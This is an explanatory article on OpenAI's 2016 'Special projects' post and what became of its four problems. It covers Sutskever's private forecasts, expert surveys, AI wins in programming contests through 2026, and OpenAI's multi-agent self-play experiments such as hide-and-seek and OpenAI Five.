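# OpenAI's 2016 "Special projects" post and what became of its four problems

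## What the post said and what its authors expected

*Special Projects*, a post of about 250 words by Ilya Sutskever, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, appeared on the website of the AI company OpenAI on July 28, 2016. The three authors invited machine learning experts to join OpenAI and start work on one of four problems: detecting an AI breakthrough that its owner keeps secret, winning online programming competitions, defending computers against hackers who use AI, and building a large simulated world full of learning agents. An agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions toward a goal.

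OpenAI was then a seven-month-old nonprofit. When it announced its founding on December 11, 2015, it reported $1 billion in commitments from backers including Altman, Elon Musk and Amazon Web Services. It expected to spend only a small part of that in the next few years (OpenAI, 2015). Sutskever was research director, and Altman and Musk were co-chairs. Today Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, Amodei runs its competitor Anthropic, and Sutskever leads Safe Superintelligence, which he co-founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024.

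### The four problems

The authors wanted research problems whose solutions mattered, not ones that were merely interesting. They looked for areas likely to be important both for the progress of AI and for its long-run effect on society. They said each problem either had "very broad implications" or dealt with emerging consequences of AI development. They did not say which description applied to which problem, but programming and simulation fit the first more naturally, and secret systems and hacking fit the second.

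The first problem was to detect whether someone is using a "covert breakthrough AI system" in the world. The authors reasoned that, with more organizations and resources going into AI research, it was increasingly likely that one organization would make an advance, keep it secret and use it maliciously. They proposed looking at the news, financial markets and online games, but did not describe what a sign of such a system would look like.

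People at OpenAI were already discussing secrecy half a year before the post. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of correspondence made public through a lawsuit and OpenAI's own posts, includes a message that Sutskever, the post's first-named author, sent on January 2, 2016 to Musk, Altman and OpenAI's chief technology officer, Greg Brockman. Sutskever was answering the objection that publishing everything could help someone unscrupulous, with a great deal of hardware, to build an unsafe AI. He replied that it would make sense to be less open as AI came closer, so he already expected OpenAI to withhold some of its science one day.

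The next problem was to build an agent that could win online programming competitions, where entrants write short programs to solve set tasks within a time limit. The authors explained why in one sentence, saying that a program able to write other programs would "for obvious reasons" be very powerful.

The cybersecurity entry contains the post's only plain forecast: "An early use of AI will be to break into computer systems." The authors wanted AI techniques that could defend against sophisticated hackers who relied heavily on AI. Such attackers became common only around 2025 and 2026, long after AI had found many other uses.

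The last item was a very large simulation in which many different agents would interact, learn over a long period, discover language and pursue a rich variety of goals. The post gave no reason for the project beyond an interest in building it.

"Special projects" did not call any of the four problems tractable, and it gave no dates or probabilities. The closest it came to judging difficulty was a remark that its authors could imagine "a lot of ways" to look for a covert system. Its stated test for choosing problems covers only importance, so a problem's inclusion doesn't show that they thought a solution was close.

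### An earlier list with teams behind it

Five weeks earlier, on June 20, 2016, OpenAI (2016) had published a different list, *OpenAI technical goals*, under the names of Sutskever, Brockman, Altman and Musk. The first goal was to measure progress with a "living metric" of how well an agent achieves what its user intends across a wide range of environments. The environments were to come from OpenAI Gym, a collection of test worlds for reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error, making behavior that earns reward more likely. The second goal was to get an off-the-shelf robot to do basic housework. The third was to build an agent that could carry out a complex task described in ordinary language and ask for clarification if the description was ambiguous. The fourth was to build a single agent that could solve any game in the initial metric.

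OpenAI had already formed teams around the robot, the language agent and the games. The July post called for people to start efforts, so it is a poor guide to what OpenAI's researchers were doing that summer. In the June post, OpenAI said it expected to add projects over time, and the four July problems are best read as candidates for such projects.

The June list was entirely about making agents more capable and measuring the result. The July list added problems concerning the conduct of other AI developers and the security of other people's computers. Neither document shows who proposed which problem, so the change can't be credited to Amodei just because his name was new in July.

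The June post was more open about difficulty than the July post. It said that OpenAI's current ideas would not be enough to reach its long-term goal. It also singled out language, saying that promising methods existed for question answering and translation, but not for carrying on a conversation, fully understanding a document or following complex instructions.

### Sutskever's private forecasts

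Dates for expected progress appear only in private correspondence. In December 2024, OpenAI released a batch of old, partly redacted emails in response to a lawsuit by Musk (OpenAI, 2024). The company chose them to show that Musk had once wanted a for-profit OpenAI, and they mention expected progress only incidentally.

In February 2016 Musk wrote that he was surprised how long AI researchers were taking to work out "concepts", and guessed that the chance of the rival laboratory DeepMind creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two to three years. Sutskever replied more cautiously that researchers also had to solve unsupervised learning (learning from unlabeled data), transfer learning (using what a system knows about one thing to learn another) and lifetime learning, and that they were "doing pretty badly with language right now". He wrote that AI was out of reach because key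 ideas were missing, and that computers might also be too slow, but nobody could tell. In his view, powerful ideas came from top people, and massive clusters of computers were well worth having but played "a less important role".

Two of the gaps on that list, lifetime learning and language, reappear five months later in the simulation item, whose agents learn over a long period and discover language. Sutskever may have seen the simulation as a way to work on these gaps, although the post does not make the connection.

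By June 12, 2017, the emphasis had moved to compute, the computing power used to train or run AI systems. Sutskever wrote in an update to Musk and Brockman that "95% of progress comes from the ability to run big experiments quickly." He argued that a large cluster used to let a laboratory run many experiments side by side, which was no great advantage, so a university could keep up with Google. Researchers had since learned to combine hundreds of processors on one experiment, making it 100 times bigger than a single machine could handle in a similar time. As a result, the smallest cluster a laboratory needed to compete had grown 10 to 100 times larger.

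A month later, on July 12, 2017, Sutskever set out a fuller theory. He wrote that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. His reasoning was that researchers lose track of their work when experiments run longer, and use a bigger model when they run shorter, so hardware limits what they can discover. Several key ideas were still missing, as in 2016, but he now expected enough hardware to lead to them. He thought deep learning hardware would become ten times faster each year for four to five years, for a total speedup of 10,000 to 100,000 times.

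The forecasts based on this were that within three years, by July 2020, robotics would be "completely solved", and AI would prove a long-standing unproven theorem and consistently win programming competitions. There would also be convincing chatbots, though none able to pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation.

Robotics is still not solved in late 2026, although a robot hand at OpenAI solved a Rubik's Cube in 2019. AI began settling famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis, in 2026. Convincing chatbots reached the general public with ChatGPT in November 2022, a little over two years behind schedule. AI systems first matched the best human teams at a programming world final in 2025.

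In the same email, Sutskever forecast when AGI, or artificial general intelligence, might arrive. He did not define the term, but OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In as little as four years, he wrote, an overnight experiment would use so much compute that there would be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", given the right algorithm. Finding that algorithm would take another two to four years of experiments in a competitive multi-agent simulation, an artificial world in which many agents act, learn and affect one another. On the fastest schedule, that puts AGI between 2023 and 2025. The email also gives the motive missing from the post, at least as Sutskever saw it a year later. He expected competition among agents to keep pushing them to become more intelligent.

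His shorter-range forecasts from the same weeks are easier to check. In June 2017 he expected OpenAI's program to solve the one-against-one version of the video game Dota 2 in a month. It took two, beating the world's best players on August 11. He expected a robot hand to manage at least one of three feats within six months, including solving a Rubik's Cube single-handed. The Rubik's Cube took more than two years. He also wrote that OpenAI would "completely solve" adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a neural network misjudge them, by the end of August 2017, but nobody has done so yet. His forecast was closest for Dota 2, a game with a clear score that a program can play against itself any number of times.

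These emails show what Sutskever thought, but not what Amodei thought. Neither Amodei nor Altman was an addressee of the July 2017 message. Altman had written to Musk in May 2015 that it was "almost definitely" impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, but he did not say when he expected it. Sutskever also had a reason to sound confident, because the July message was a request for resources. It asked for growth from 600 to 5,000 graphics processors as soon as possible, at an upfront cost of up to $12 million, and for a staff of 200 by January 2020, up from 55. It included an assurance that AGI could ultimately be built with less than $10 billion in hardware. Sutskever and Brockman had been more guarded in the public founding announcement, where they wrote that it was hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach.

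### What other researchers expected

A survey that closed a month before the post shows how far these views were from those of the rest of the field. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Of these, 352 (21%) answered between May 3 and June 28, 2016. The main question concerned "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half the questions asked for the year by which the chance of this would reach 10%, 50% or 90%, and the rest asked for the chance by a given year. The survey team fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

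On average, respondents gave a 50% chance within 45 years, by 2061, and a 10% chance within nine years, by 2025. Sutskever's fastest schedule for AGI therefore ended at about the date by which the average respondent saw a 10% chance. The disagreement is somewhat smaller than it sounds, because the survey's "every task" is a stricter standard than the Charter's "most economically valuable work". The survey numbers are also uncertain. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave 30 years, while those from North America gave 74. When the team asked about the automation of all occupations, which is logically nearly the same question, the answer was 122 years.

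No question dealt with programming contests. The closest milestone was writing concise, readable Python code for simple algorithms such as quicksort, a standard sorting method, given a specification and some examples. The 36 people who considered it gave it even odds of being reached within 8.2 years, by 2024. Codex, which OpenAI released in 2021, could write such functions. It was a language model, a neural network trained to predict text, including program code. It met the milestone only loosely, because it had trained on public code in which quicksort is common. Grace and colleagues reported an estimate of 43.4 years for proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals. A year later, Sutskever allowed three years for proving a long-standing theorem.

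*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported that the even-odds date for high-level machine intelligence moved only one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, to 2060, and then dropped to 2047 in the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. The forecast wait for publishable theorems had shrunk to 22 years. Respondents gave 27 years, to about 2050, for solving a long-standing problem such as the Riemann hypothesis or another Millennium Prize problem. On that question, Sutskever's forecast was about six years too early, and the midpoint of the survey forecast was about 24 years too late.

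In the version of their paper published in October 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 narrower tasks with the 2016 answers and found that the newer forecasts put 15 of them further in the future. That month, AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, said in its *FAQ* that a fourth round had taken place in 2024 and that its results were "coming soon". A separate panel, using a different definition of AGI, gave more recent forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree AGI exists before 2100 and, if so, expected that in 2050.

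Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that the same pattern had persisted, with AI experts expecting too little progress and company leaders mostly being a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what leaders promised in six months arrived in six to 18 months. At the same ratio, a three-year forecast would come true after three to nine years. Sutskever's took roughly five years for chatbots, eight for programming contests and nine for mathematics. His robotics forecast is still unresolved.

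## Programs that win programming competitions

OpenAI wanted an agent that could win online programming competitions. In these competitions, a server runs each entrant's program on hidden tests and tells the entrant whether it passed. The tests limit running time and memory, so a correct program fails if it is too slow.

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi et al., 2022) gives an example problem of medium difficulty from Codeforces, a website whose weekly contests draw tens of thousands of people. Entrants must write a program that takes two strings of letters and decides whether someone typing the first could end up with the second by pressing Backspace in place of some of the letters. The strings can be 100,000 letters long, and the program has two seconds to run. Trying every combination of key presses would take longer than the age of the universe, so the entrant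 has to notice that it's enough to compare the strings from the end. If the last letters match, the program moves on to the letters before them. If not, it skips two letters of the first string, because each Backspace takes the place of one letter and deletes another. The finished program is about 25 lines long, and most of the difficulty is in finding the idea.

Algorithm contests use problems like this one, which have exact solutions. In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), university teams of three share one computer for five hours. A team gets credit for a problem only if its program passes every test. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is for school students, who work alone in two five-hour sessions. They can score up to 600 points, with partial credit for solving easier versions of a problem. They can make up to 50 submissions per problem.

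Heuristic contests pose a problem that is too hard to solve exactly in the time available, such as planning a factory's production, and reward the entrant whose program finds the best answers. The rules of *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), a contest run by the Japanese platform AtCoder, let contestants resubmit every five minutes and see a provisional ranking. AtCoder then decides the final ranking on new inputs, so tuning a program to the earlier inputs helps little.

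### From predicting code to reasoning

OpenAI is not known to have started a project on programming competitions after the post. Sutskever mentions none in his updates of June and July 2017, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, although parts of the published correspondence are redacted. The method that eventually worked began with language models, which the post does not mention.

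OpenAI's Codex solved few contest problems. AlphaCode, which DeepMind presented in early 2022, was the first system to reach the level of an ordinary contestant. DeepMind trained a language model first on 715 gigabytes of public code, then on about 13,000 contest problems with correct and incorrect human solutions. For each new problem, the model wrote many candidate programs, sometimes a million or more, half in Python and half in C++.

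The system then had to choose ten of these programs to submit. It first ran them on the few example tests in the problem statement, which eliminated about 99%. Thousands could still remain, many of them the same solution written differently, so a second model generated extra test inputs and the system grouped together programs that gave the same outputs. It submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest. Li and colleagues suggest this worked because correct programs all behave the same way, while incorrect ones make different errors.

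In simulations of ten recent Codeforces contests, AlphaCode ranked on average in the top 54.3% of participants. It also solved 34.2% of problems in a separate test set, all published after its training data. Earlier systems had solved about 1% to 5% of comparable problems. AlphaCode was still far from winning competitions, and it relied mostly on generating an enormous number of candidate solutions.

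The next advance came from reasoning models, which are language models further trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Contest problems suit this training because a computer can grade every attempt.

*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple version of the procedure, used at the chip maker Nvidia. At each step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 64 problems. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if the program passed all the tests and 0 otherwise. Training then made attempts with rewards above the average for that problem more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of the 16 attempts passed, for example, the average reward was 0.25, so the successes were 0.75 above average and the failures 0.25 below it. If all 16 passed or all 16 failed, every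 reward equaled the average, so the model learned only from problems it solved in some attempts but not all.

OpenAI's first reasoning model was o1, released in 2024. For that year's IOI, the company built a specialized version called o1-ioi, with extra training on programming and a hand-designed strategy much like AlphaCode's. Its successor, o3, had more reinforcement learning but no strategy designed for contests. El-Kishky, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, compared them in simulated Codeforces contests that took place after the models' training data ended:

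| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile among competitors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, not a reasoning model | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, without the strategy | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, with the full strategy | 2214 | 98th |
| o3, early version | 2724 | 99.8th |

The hand-designed strategy gained o1-ioi about 400 points, but o3 scored another 510 points higher without one. The IOI results were similar. At the 2024 contest, o1-ioi had the same ten hours and 50 submissions per problem as the human contestants. The team had split each problem into its subtasks, and the system generated 10,000 programs for each subtask, grouped them by behavior and ranked the groups. It scored 213 points, near the middle of the field. Choosing submissions at random would have given 156. With 10,000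 submissions per problem it reached 362.14, just above the gold medal threshold of about 360, so it had often generated good programs but failed to select them.

El-Kishky and colleagues later gave o3 the same six problems. It attempted each whole problem about 1,000 times, and they submitted the 50 attempts that had used the most computation. It scored 395.64, enough for gold. During training, o3 had learned to check its work, often by writing a slow but simple program alongside the fast one and comparing their answers on small cases.

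This isn't a clean test of learned against hand-designed strategies, because o3 also had much more training, and choosing the longest attempts is itself a simple hand-designed strategy. Hand-designed strategies were still in use in 2026, when Ficek and colleagues used one that submits ten varied programs, feeds the scores back to the model and repeats the process up to five times. It raised their larger model's score on the 2025 IOI problems from 304 to 502 points.

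Reinforcement learning also contributed little to their smaller model. Training it on 1.2 million worked solutions from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, another company's reasoning model, raised its single-attempt score on those problems from 21.7% to 46.7% of the maximum, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 48.5%. Imitating an existing reasoning model seems to be an easier way to build a new one than relying on reinforcement learning.

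### Contest results in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, an OpenAI model competed in the heuristic division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo, a contest that OpenAI sponsored. It ran without human help for ten hours under the same rules as the human finalists, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*. It led for most of the contest but lost to Przemysław Dębiak, a former OpenAI employee who competes as Psyho. Dębiak scored 1,812,272,558,909 points and the model 1,654,675,725,406. His score was 9.5% higher, as heise's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) also calculated. The other ten human finalists finished behind the model.

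OpenAI did not enter the algorithm division that year, because its models weren't yet good enough, but it did well in student competitions soon afterwards. At the 2025 IOI, one of its systems placed behind only five of the 330 human contestants.

In the ICPC World Finals, 139 teams competed on September 4, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Google reasoning models achieve gold-level scores in ICPC coding contest* (2025). OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems within the five-hour limit, one more than the best human team, but it competed in a separate AI track and so did not take the title. OpenAI said it used a combination of general-purpose reasoning models with no special training for the ICPC (quoted in Willison, 2025). GPT-5 solved 11 problems. An experimental model solved the hardest problem on the ninth submission and also chose which programs to submit. The models could run code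 but had no internet access. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think competed remotely and solved 10 problems, which Google DeepMind (2025) said would have placed it second among the university teams.

On December 14, 2025, ALE-Agent, an AI agent built by the Japanese company Sakana AI, won an ordinary online contest, AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058, ahead of 804 people. Sakana AI had entered it with AtCoder's permission. Entrants had four hours to plan how to produce apples over 500 steps, using machines that make apples, machines that build those machines, and so on.

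Sakana's ALE-Agent ran on other companies' models, making 2,654 calls to GPT-5.2 and 2,119 to Gemini 3 Pro. It wrote many programs in parallel and used the results to guide its next attempts, at a total cost of about $1,300. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected it to be hard for language models because a good solution seemed to need human insight from experiments. Nochide found little of that insight in the agent's logs. The agent had instead tried a vast number of promising variations and found an effective search method that Nochide had not anticipated. The win was the agent's first, and its results over all its contests ranked it only 66th among active competitors.

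OpenAI returned to the AtCoder finals in July 2026, again as sponsor, and won both divisions. The organizers had picked a heuristic problem meant to favor humans, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), but the system won by a wide margin. Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score.

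The algorithm final the next day had five problems and lasted seven hours. OpenAI's system solved all five and scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the runner-up, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). None of the 12 human finalists solved problem C or E. The system solved C quickly but needed about three hours for D. The point values in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) imply that the runner-up solved D but not C, so the hardest problems for people were not always the hardest for the system.

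Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said the system consisted of a model comparable to GPT-5.6 and a small amount of software that let the model use more computation on each problem. The system had no internet access. Minaiev said that six months earlier it could not have solved most of the problems.

In August, Nvidia's system outscored every contestant at IOI 2026 in Tashkent, with 535.4 points out of 600. The human champion, Xu Qiwen, scored 498.27 in a field of nearly 400, according to People's Daily's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). Ficek and colleagues ran the system during the contest, before the problems became public, with the same time limits and submission rules and no internet access. But the run was unofficial, IOI staff did not supervise it, and it used up to 760 of Nvidia's high-end processors at once. Five later runs with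 a simpler procedure scored between 495.0 and 545.8, so at least one fell just short of the champion's score.

### When the goal was reached

The post asked for an agent that could "win online programming competitions". Sakana's victory in December 2025 fits those words best, because its agent finished first in an online contest open to the public. OpenAI's result at the ICPC world final three months earlier was more impressive in some ways, because its system solved every problem, but that contest was held onsite and had a separate AI track. By that measure, the goal took almost nine and a half years to reach.

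Sutskever forecast in 2017 that AI would consistently win programming competitions by July 2020. Sakana's agent did not meet that standard, since it placed 66th overall. The best date for meeting it is July 2026, when OpenAI's system won both kinds of contest in the same week against some of the best programmers in the world. Minaiev also said that in tests on earlier contests, the system had usually solved every problem in under an hour. Two wins are limited evidence of consistency, and both came in exhibition matches at an event that OpenAI sponsored. But AtCoder set the problems and published the rules, and the margins were large. Nvidia's score a month later makes it less likely that the wins were a fluke or that only OpenAI could achieve them.

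On this reading, the forecast came true after nine years rather than three. Using the ICPC result instead would shorten the six-year delay to a little over five years.

### Whether such a program is "very powerful"

"Special projects" doesn't specify what kind of power a program-writing program would have. It could be the ability to find security flaws in other people's software or to produce much more software.

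In programming contests, unlike most programming work, the problem statement specifies exactly what the program must do, tests determine whether it works, and nobody has to maintain it afterwards. Even so, the training that made models better at contests also made them better at other programming. El-Kishky and colleagues tested the same models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems in existing software projects, and o3 solved 22.8 percentage points more of them than o1. El-Kishky told Crouse (2025), in *How OpenAI Trained to Beat the World's Best Coders*, that the contests were "not really an end goal in themselves" but a way to measure progress.

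The best evidence on software output comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, and compared how their work changed. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%.

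The effect shrank at each later stage of the work. With all three kinds of tool, developers produced about 17 times as many lines of code, but worked on only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases (versions packaged for users). Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that people still have to review code and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, so more of one does little to make up for a lack of the other.

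A simplified version of their model shows how strong this limit is. Let C be the amount of code and H the human effort at the next stage, weighted equally. With an elasticity of 0.25, output at that stage is (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3), which equals 1 when C and H are both 1. If AI then makes code unlimited while human effort stays the same, the first term disappears and output rises to the cube root of 2, a gain of about 26%. Under these assumptions, output can't rise further unless AI also takes over some of the human work.

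New apps have increased since mid-2025, especially in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined. The apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where some of the gains may be. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, so the matching may not account for every other reason for their higher output.

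A 30% increase in releases would be a large effect for most new tools, but it is much smaller than one might expect from a program that beats every human finalist at writing code. The study doesn't rule out a larger effect later. Agents that can reliably review and test code would remove some of the bottleneck, and the newest systems have had little time to affect the data.

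## A simulated world of many learning agents

The post's simulation item gives four criteria for judging later work: many different agents, learning over a long period, language that the agents discover, and a rich variety of goals. The phrase "long-lived agents" suggests that each agent has one continuous life rather than playing millions of short games. A world with only one way to win would not meet the criterion for goals. Sutskever and colleagues gave no numbers, so how many agents or goals is enough is a matter of judgment.

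### The case for self-play

Sutskever explained the idea under the heading "Self play as a key path to AGI" in his June 2017 update, one of the emails OpenAI released. Self-play means training agents against copies of themselves, so their opponents improve as they do.

An agent learns little from an opponent that it always beats or never beats, because nothing it tries changes the result. A copy of itself is a more useful opponent because it is always about as good as the agent. Sutskever compared this to a group of children, who find each other's company challenging, and thought the same would be true of a group of superintelligences. An agent can get ahead only by outsmarting the others, which then improve too, so he expected agents to become more intelligent "without bound". Nobody would have to design a complicated world, because a game with simple rules can have an immensely complex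 best strategy. The email mentions two experiments already under way, one with wrestling ant-shaped robots and one with agents learning to develop a language.

Bansal, Pachocki, Sutskever and colleagues published a version of the argument in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* in October 2017. In *Meta Learning and Self Play*, the abstract of a talk, Sutskever wrote that self-play is also attractive because it converts compute into data, which means a laboratory can get more training data by running more games.

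But beating an equal opponent isn't always progress. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always plays rock loses to a successor that always plays paper. Paper then loses to scissors, and scissors to rock. Each version beats the one before it, yet after three rounds of training the agent is back where it started. Its win rate doesn't reveal the problem, because an agent playing a copy of itself can expect to win as often as it loses, however skilled it is. The usual remedy is to keep old versions as opponents. An agent that meets rock, paper and scissors equally often gains nothing by always playing one of them.

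Bansal and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they trained simulated bodies, some humanlike and some four-legged, in four one-against-one games, including sumo wrestling and penalty kicks. In sumo, the winner earned 1,000 points and the loser lost 1,000, and in a draw both lost 1,000. Some wrestlers learned to charge, and their opponents learned to step aside at the edge of the ring, though nobody had rewarded either tactic. But after very long training, agents specialized against their particular opponents, and win rates swung back and forth as each adapted to the other.

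Training against earlier versions of their opponents helped the agents. Humanlike wrestlers that trained only against the latest version won 25% of their matches against agents trained in other ways. Those whose opponents came from the more recent half of training won 63%. Including opponents from the beginning of training lowered this to 35%, possibly because the earliest ones couldn't stand up, so the others learned little from them.

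A game also gives its players no reason to learn anything that doesn't help them win. Perfect players of tic-tac-toe always draw and have nothing left to learn. Go is far deeper, but a program can beat every human at Go and still be unable to do anything else. For self-play to lead to AGI, the game would have to keep rewarding new abilities, and the agents would have to be able to use those abilities elsewhere. Sutskever did not argue for either point in the email.

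OpenAI's leaders remained confident. Sutskever's July 2017 forecast of AGI relied on such a simulation. On January 31, 2018, Brockman told Musk that OpenAI had "a credible path (self-play in a competitive multiagent environment)" for its software, and that Dota and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had validated it. Both were weak evidence for the many-agent world described in the post. The Dota result came from one-on-one play, Go also has two players, and AlphaGo had learned partly from human games.

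In December 2018 Altman reported "good progress in the multi-agent environment", where agents were building simple structures together and playing laser tag. By then it was one item on a list with robot hands and language.

### OpenAI's experiments, 2017 to 2019

OpenAI explored parts of the idea in at least five projects, counting the wrestlers. It is unclear whether the 2016 post led to any of them.

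In *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, Mordatch and Abbeel (2017) gave small groups of agents a reason to communicate. The agents moved around a flat world with colored landmarks. Each had a private goal, such as getting another agent to go to the green landmark, and the whole group shared the reward. At each step, an agent could emit one of up to 20 symbols, which had no meaning at the start. Each agent saw the world from its own randomly rotated viewpoint, so a word for "top left" would have been useless.

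The agents came to use separate symbols for colors, actions and one another, and combined them. "Go to" typically came first, so that the listener could start moving before it learned where to go. In worlds with only one landmark, the agents developed no word for it. The average test score was −0.39 with communication and −0.92 without (higher is better).

Mordatch and Abbeel did have to encourage this by penalizing agents for speaking and for using large vocabularies, and by rewarding them for working out each other's goals. They found that the vocabulary penalty was part of the reason agents combined words. The agents also had little to talk about, since their only actions were going to a place, looking at it and doing nothing.

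Neural MMO had far more agents. Suarez released its first public version during a 2018 internship at OpenAI and later continued it as an open-source project elsewhere. *Neural MMO* (2019) contrasts typical game benchmarks, which have a few players and a narrow task, with life on Earth, where the environment persists and new species keep appearing.

OpenAI ran up to 100 copies of the Neural MMO world at once, each with 128 agents that had to find food and water and could fight. An agent earned one point for every step it stayed alive. Individual agents died, but the world did not reset. When there were more agents, competition drove them to explore more of the map. Separate populations tended to settle in their own areas as the number of populations grew. Agents from larger worlds did better than those from smaller ones when the researchers put them together. But agents could only move and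 attack, so they could not speak, and survival was their only goal.

### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) reports the experiment that best supports Sutskever's argument. One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in a simulated physical world with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. An agent could observe the position and velocity of objects and other agents, as well as the size of objects, but only if they were in its line of sight and within a 135-degree cone in front of it. It also had 30 range sensors around its body. It could move, grab an object or lock an object in place, and only its own team could unlock what it had locked.

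Each game lasted 240 steps. For the first 40%, the seekers could not move and nobody earned reward. After that, hiders earned a point when all of them were hidden and lost a point when a seeker saw any of them, while seekers got the opposite reward. Agents that strayed too far from the play area lost 10 points. Agents earned nothing for using boxes or ramps.

At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them. The seekers took another 75 million games to learn to use a ramp to jump into the shelters. Ten million games later, the hiders were locking the ramps at the edge of the play area before they built anything.

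Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last stage. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes first. Baker told Quanta Magazine that the team was "definitely surprised" by the box riding.

Each strategy created a new problem for the other team, as expected from Sutskever's argument. OpenAI wrote that such competition "may one day produce extremely complex and intelligent behavior." But box riding relied on a quirk of the simulation, which let agents push themselves along while standing on a box they were holding. Baker and colleagues also thought this world probably allowed no stages beyond the six they had seen.

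The skills carried over poorly to other tasks. The researchers gave the agents five new tasks with the same kinds of objects, and compared them with agents that had no previous training and agents trained to seek out unfamiliar situations. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both on three tasks. They learned to build a shelter around a cylinder a little more slowly than agents starting from scratch, despite having built shelters in millions of games. Baker and colleagues suggest that the agents' skills were too entangled with one another to reuse easily.

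The sumo wrestlers had done better at a new task. In one test, a wrestler stayed upright in a simulated wind for 327 steps on average, compared with 139 for an agent trained only to walk. But much of sumo is staying upright while being pushed, so the new task was similar to the original game.

### OpenAI Five

OpenAI's largest self-play experiment was OpenAI Five, a system that played the full team version of Dota 2, in which two teams of five characters each try to destroy a structure in the other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how five copies of one neural network controlled a team. Each copy observed about 16,000 values at a time and made about 20,000 decisions in a 45-minute game. The system earned rewards for winning and for intermediate successes such as collecting resources, minus whatever the other team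 earned. To avoid cycling through the same strategies, it played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones.

By June 2018 the system was playing 180 years' worth of games every day, according to OpenAI (2018). A much larger version of an existing method was enough for planning over long games, although the team had expected to need fundamentally new methods.

On April 13, 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the Dota 2 world champions, by two games to none. OpenAI knew that clever strategies could beat its earlier one-against-one program, so it let the public look for weaknesses in this one. Berner and colleagues report that the system won 99.4% of 7,257 games, or 99.0% excluding the 3,140 that the human side abandoned. Twenty-nine teams beat it at least once. However, the system supported only 17 of Dota 2's 117 heroes and followed hand-written rules when buying items.

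The project also produced evidence that a long period of learning can hold a network back. OpenAI Five trained for ten months while the game and the team's software kept changing, and engineers adapted the network to the changes more than 20 times. They then trained a new network from scratch on the final version, which took two months and about a fifth of the compute. The new network beat the old one in over 98% of games. The old one had stopped improving at a lower level of skill.

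The table compares all five projects with the post's description.

| Project | Many different agents | Learning over a long period | Discovered language | Variety of goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent language, 2017 | No, small groups sharing one network | No | Yes, up to 20 symbols | Slight, three kinds of action |
| Competitive self-play, 2017 | No, two at a time | No, separate matches | No | No, one aim per game |
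| Neural MMO, 2019 | Partly, 128 agents with similar networks | Partly, a lasting world but mortal agents | No | No, survival |
| Hide-and-seek, 2019 | No, at most six | No, 240-step games | No | No, hiding or seeking |
| OpenAI Five, 2018–2019 | Partly, ten varied heroes | Partly, ten months of separate games | No | No, winning |

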